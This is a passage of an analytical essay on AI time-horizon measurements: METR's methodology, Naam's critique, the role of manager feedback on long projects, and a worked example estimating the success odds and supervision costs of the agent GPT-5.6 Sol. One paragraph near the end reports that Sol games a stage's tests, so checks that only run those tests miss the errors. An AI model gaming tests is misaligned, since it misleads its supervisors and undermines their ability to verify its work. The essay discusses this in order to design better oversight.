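Any comparison with METR's figure also has to separate tasks that agents completed alone from those they completed with help. OpenAI's 46% covers only unaided work, while its September data on successful tasks include many assisted ones. If the internal horizon in Naam's ratio counts assisted successes, the unaided horizon is even shorter and the true gap is larger. If it counts only unaided work, it leaves out successes that researchers achieved by stepping in, so it understates the value of assisted work, as METR's figure does.

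Naam's addendum considers three objections: that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly affect the 80% horizon. If 15% of the requests were impossible as written, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. The objection about Anthropic is hard to settle because, as Naam complains, the company has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

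METR's position is closer to Naam's than the title *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* suggests. METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a 33-fold difference in horizons between its software tasks and a company's daily work would not contradict its results. Naam credits METR with recognising the problem and working on it. He disagrees more sharply with forecasters who extend the chart and assume that it describes ordinary work.

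### A three-year project with or without a manager

In its January note, METR described two things a three-year time horizon could mean. The AI might be able to replace a person on a three-year project while getting the same feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole project with no feedback. METR said there was no right answer, because none of its tasks involved a back-and-forth with a person.

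Feedback from a manager hardly matters for a two-hour task, since an employee can often finish one without speaking to anyone. But almost nobody works on a three-year project without feedback. If the human times for such a project came from employees with managers, testing the agent without one would hold it to a higher standard than those employees.

The two readings can give very different results for the same agent. A project that would take a person three working years is about 6,000 hours of work, or 150 weeks of 40 hours. An agent with a 40-hour horizon has essentially no chance of completing it alone. But suppose a manager checks each week's worth of work and has the agent redo it when it is wrong. Each attempt has an even chance of success, so the project takes about 300 attempts. At 30 minutes a check, the manager spends 150 hours instead of the 6,000 a person would need to do the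 work. The agent's horizon is therefore one week without help and at least three years with a perfect manager.

Real managers miss mistakes, and even with a 99% catch rate at every check, the chance that all 150 accepted weeks are right is only 22%. Human projects survive because people find and fix old mistakes, and an agent's project would need the same. The example also assumes that the work divides into weeks, which is least likely for the projects that need the most judgment. A published horizon of months or years should therefore come with a description of the feedback the agent received and how much of a person's time that feedback took.

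### A worked reading of an 11-hour horizon

GPT-5.6 Sol has a published time horizon of 11.3 hours. To estimate its chance of finishing an eight-hour programming job alone, a user needs to know whether the job would take eight hours for someone who knows the project well or for a newcomer, because METR's horizon is closer to a newcomer's time. If it would take eight hours for someone who knows the project well, a newcomer might take 40 hours or more, and Sol's chance would then be 9% or less. If it would take a newcomer eight hours, Sol's chance is 61%, but someone who knows the project could perhaps do the job in an hour or two and has little to gain from using Sol.

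The clearest case is a supervisor who is new to the project and would also need about eight hours to do the job. In that case, the horizon implies a 61% chance that Sol finishes the job alone, or between 33% and 87% across METR's interval. The horizon can also help the supervisor decide how often to check the work. Sol has an 88% chance of getting a two-hour stage right, so if the job were split into four such stages, few would need to be repeated.

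The horizon is much less useful for work that has to be almost perfect. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The constant-rate model puts Sol's 98% horizon at about 20 minutes, while METR's formula, with the slope from the earlier example, gives about seven minutes. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, far more than its suite contained.

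It also can't show whether supervising Sol would save time, which depends on how many interventions the job needs, how long each check takes and what share of errors the person catches. The table compares three ways of handling the same eight-hour job. In the first, the person leaves Sol alone. In the other two, they check after each two-hour stage and spend 15 minutes on a correction whenever they find an error. If the final result is wrong, they find out when they use it and do the whole job by hand. The times exclude writing the initial instructions, which all three require.

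| Sol's true horizon | Left alone | Six-minute checks that catch 80% of errors | 45-minute checks that catch 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5.4 hours | 2.5 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 11.3 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.3 hours | 5.0 hours |
| 40 hours | 1.0 hour | 0.7 hours | 3.6 hours |

At the published horizon, quick and fairly reliable checks save the person 1.8 hours compared with leaving Sol alone. Slow checks that miss half the errors add 1.9 hours, but they raise the chance of a correct result from 61% to 78%, so they might still be worthwhile if a wrong result would do serious damage. The slow checks take nearly four times as much of the person's time as the quick ones. That difference is almost as large as the fivefold difference that uncertainty in the horizon makes for someone who leaves Sol alone.

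The supervisor makes only 0.4 corrections per job on average with the better checks, and 0.2 with the worse ones. A low number of corrections can therefore mean that the agent made few errors or that the person missed them, so the number is useful only alongside a catch rate. Like the earlier eight-stage example, the table assumes that a rerun succeeds as often as a first attempt.

Sol's cheating also makes checking harder. If the agent games a stage's tests, a six-minute check that consists of running those tests will miss it. The person may have to read the code, which makes each check longer, or accept a lower catch rate. Either change moves the person from the middle column towards the last one.

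A supervisor can time their checks and count their interventions over the first few jobs. Their catch rate is harder to measure because they can't record the errors they miss. A second person can help estimate it by independently reviewing some of the same work. If the second person finds ten errors and the supervisor had already found six of them, the supervisor's catch rate is about 60%. This estimate will be too high if both people tend to miss the same errors.

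Researchers could collect all three numbers in trials like METR's fixed-task pilot, which already counted active human time. METR's January note suggests using screen recordings or code editor logs to see how people divide that time.
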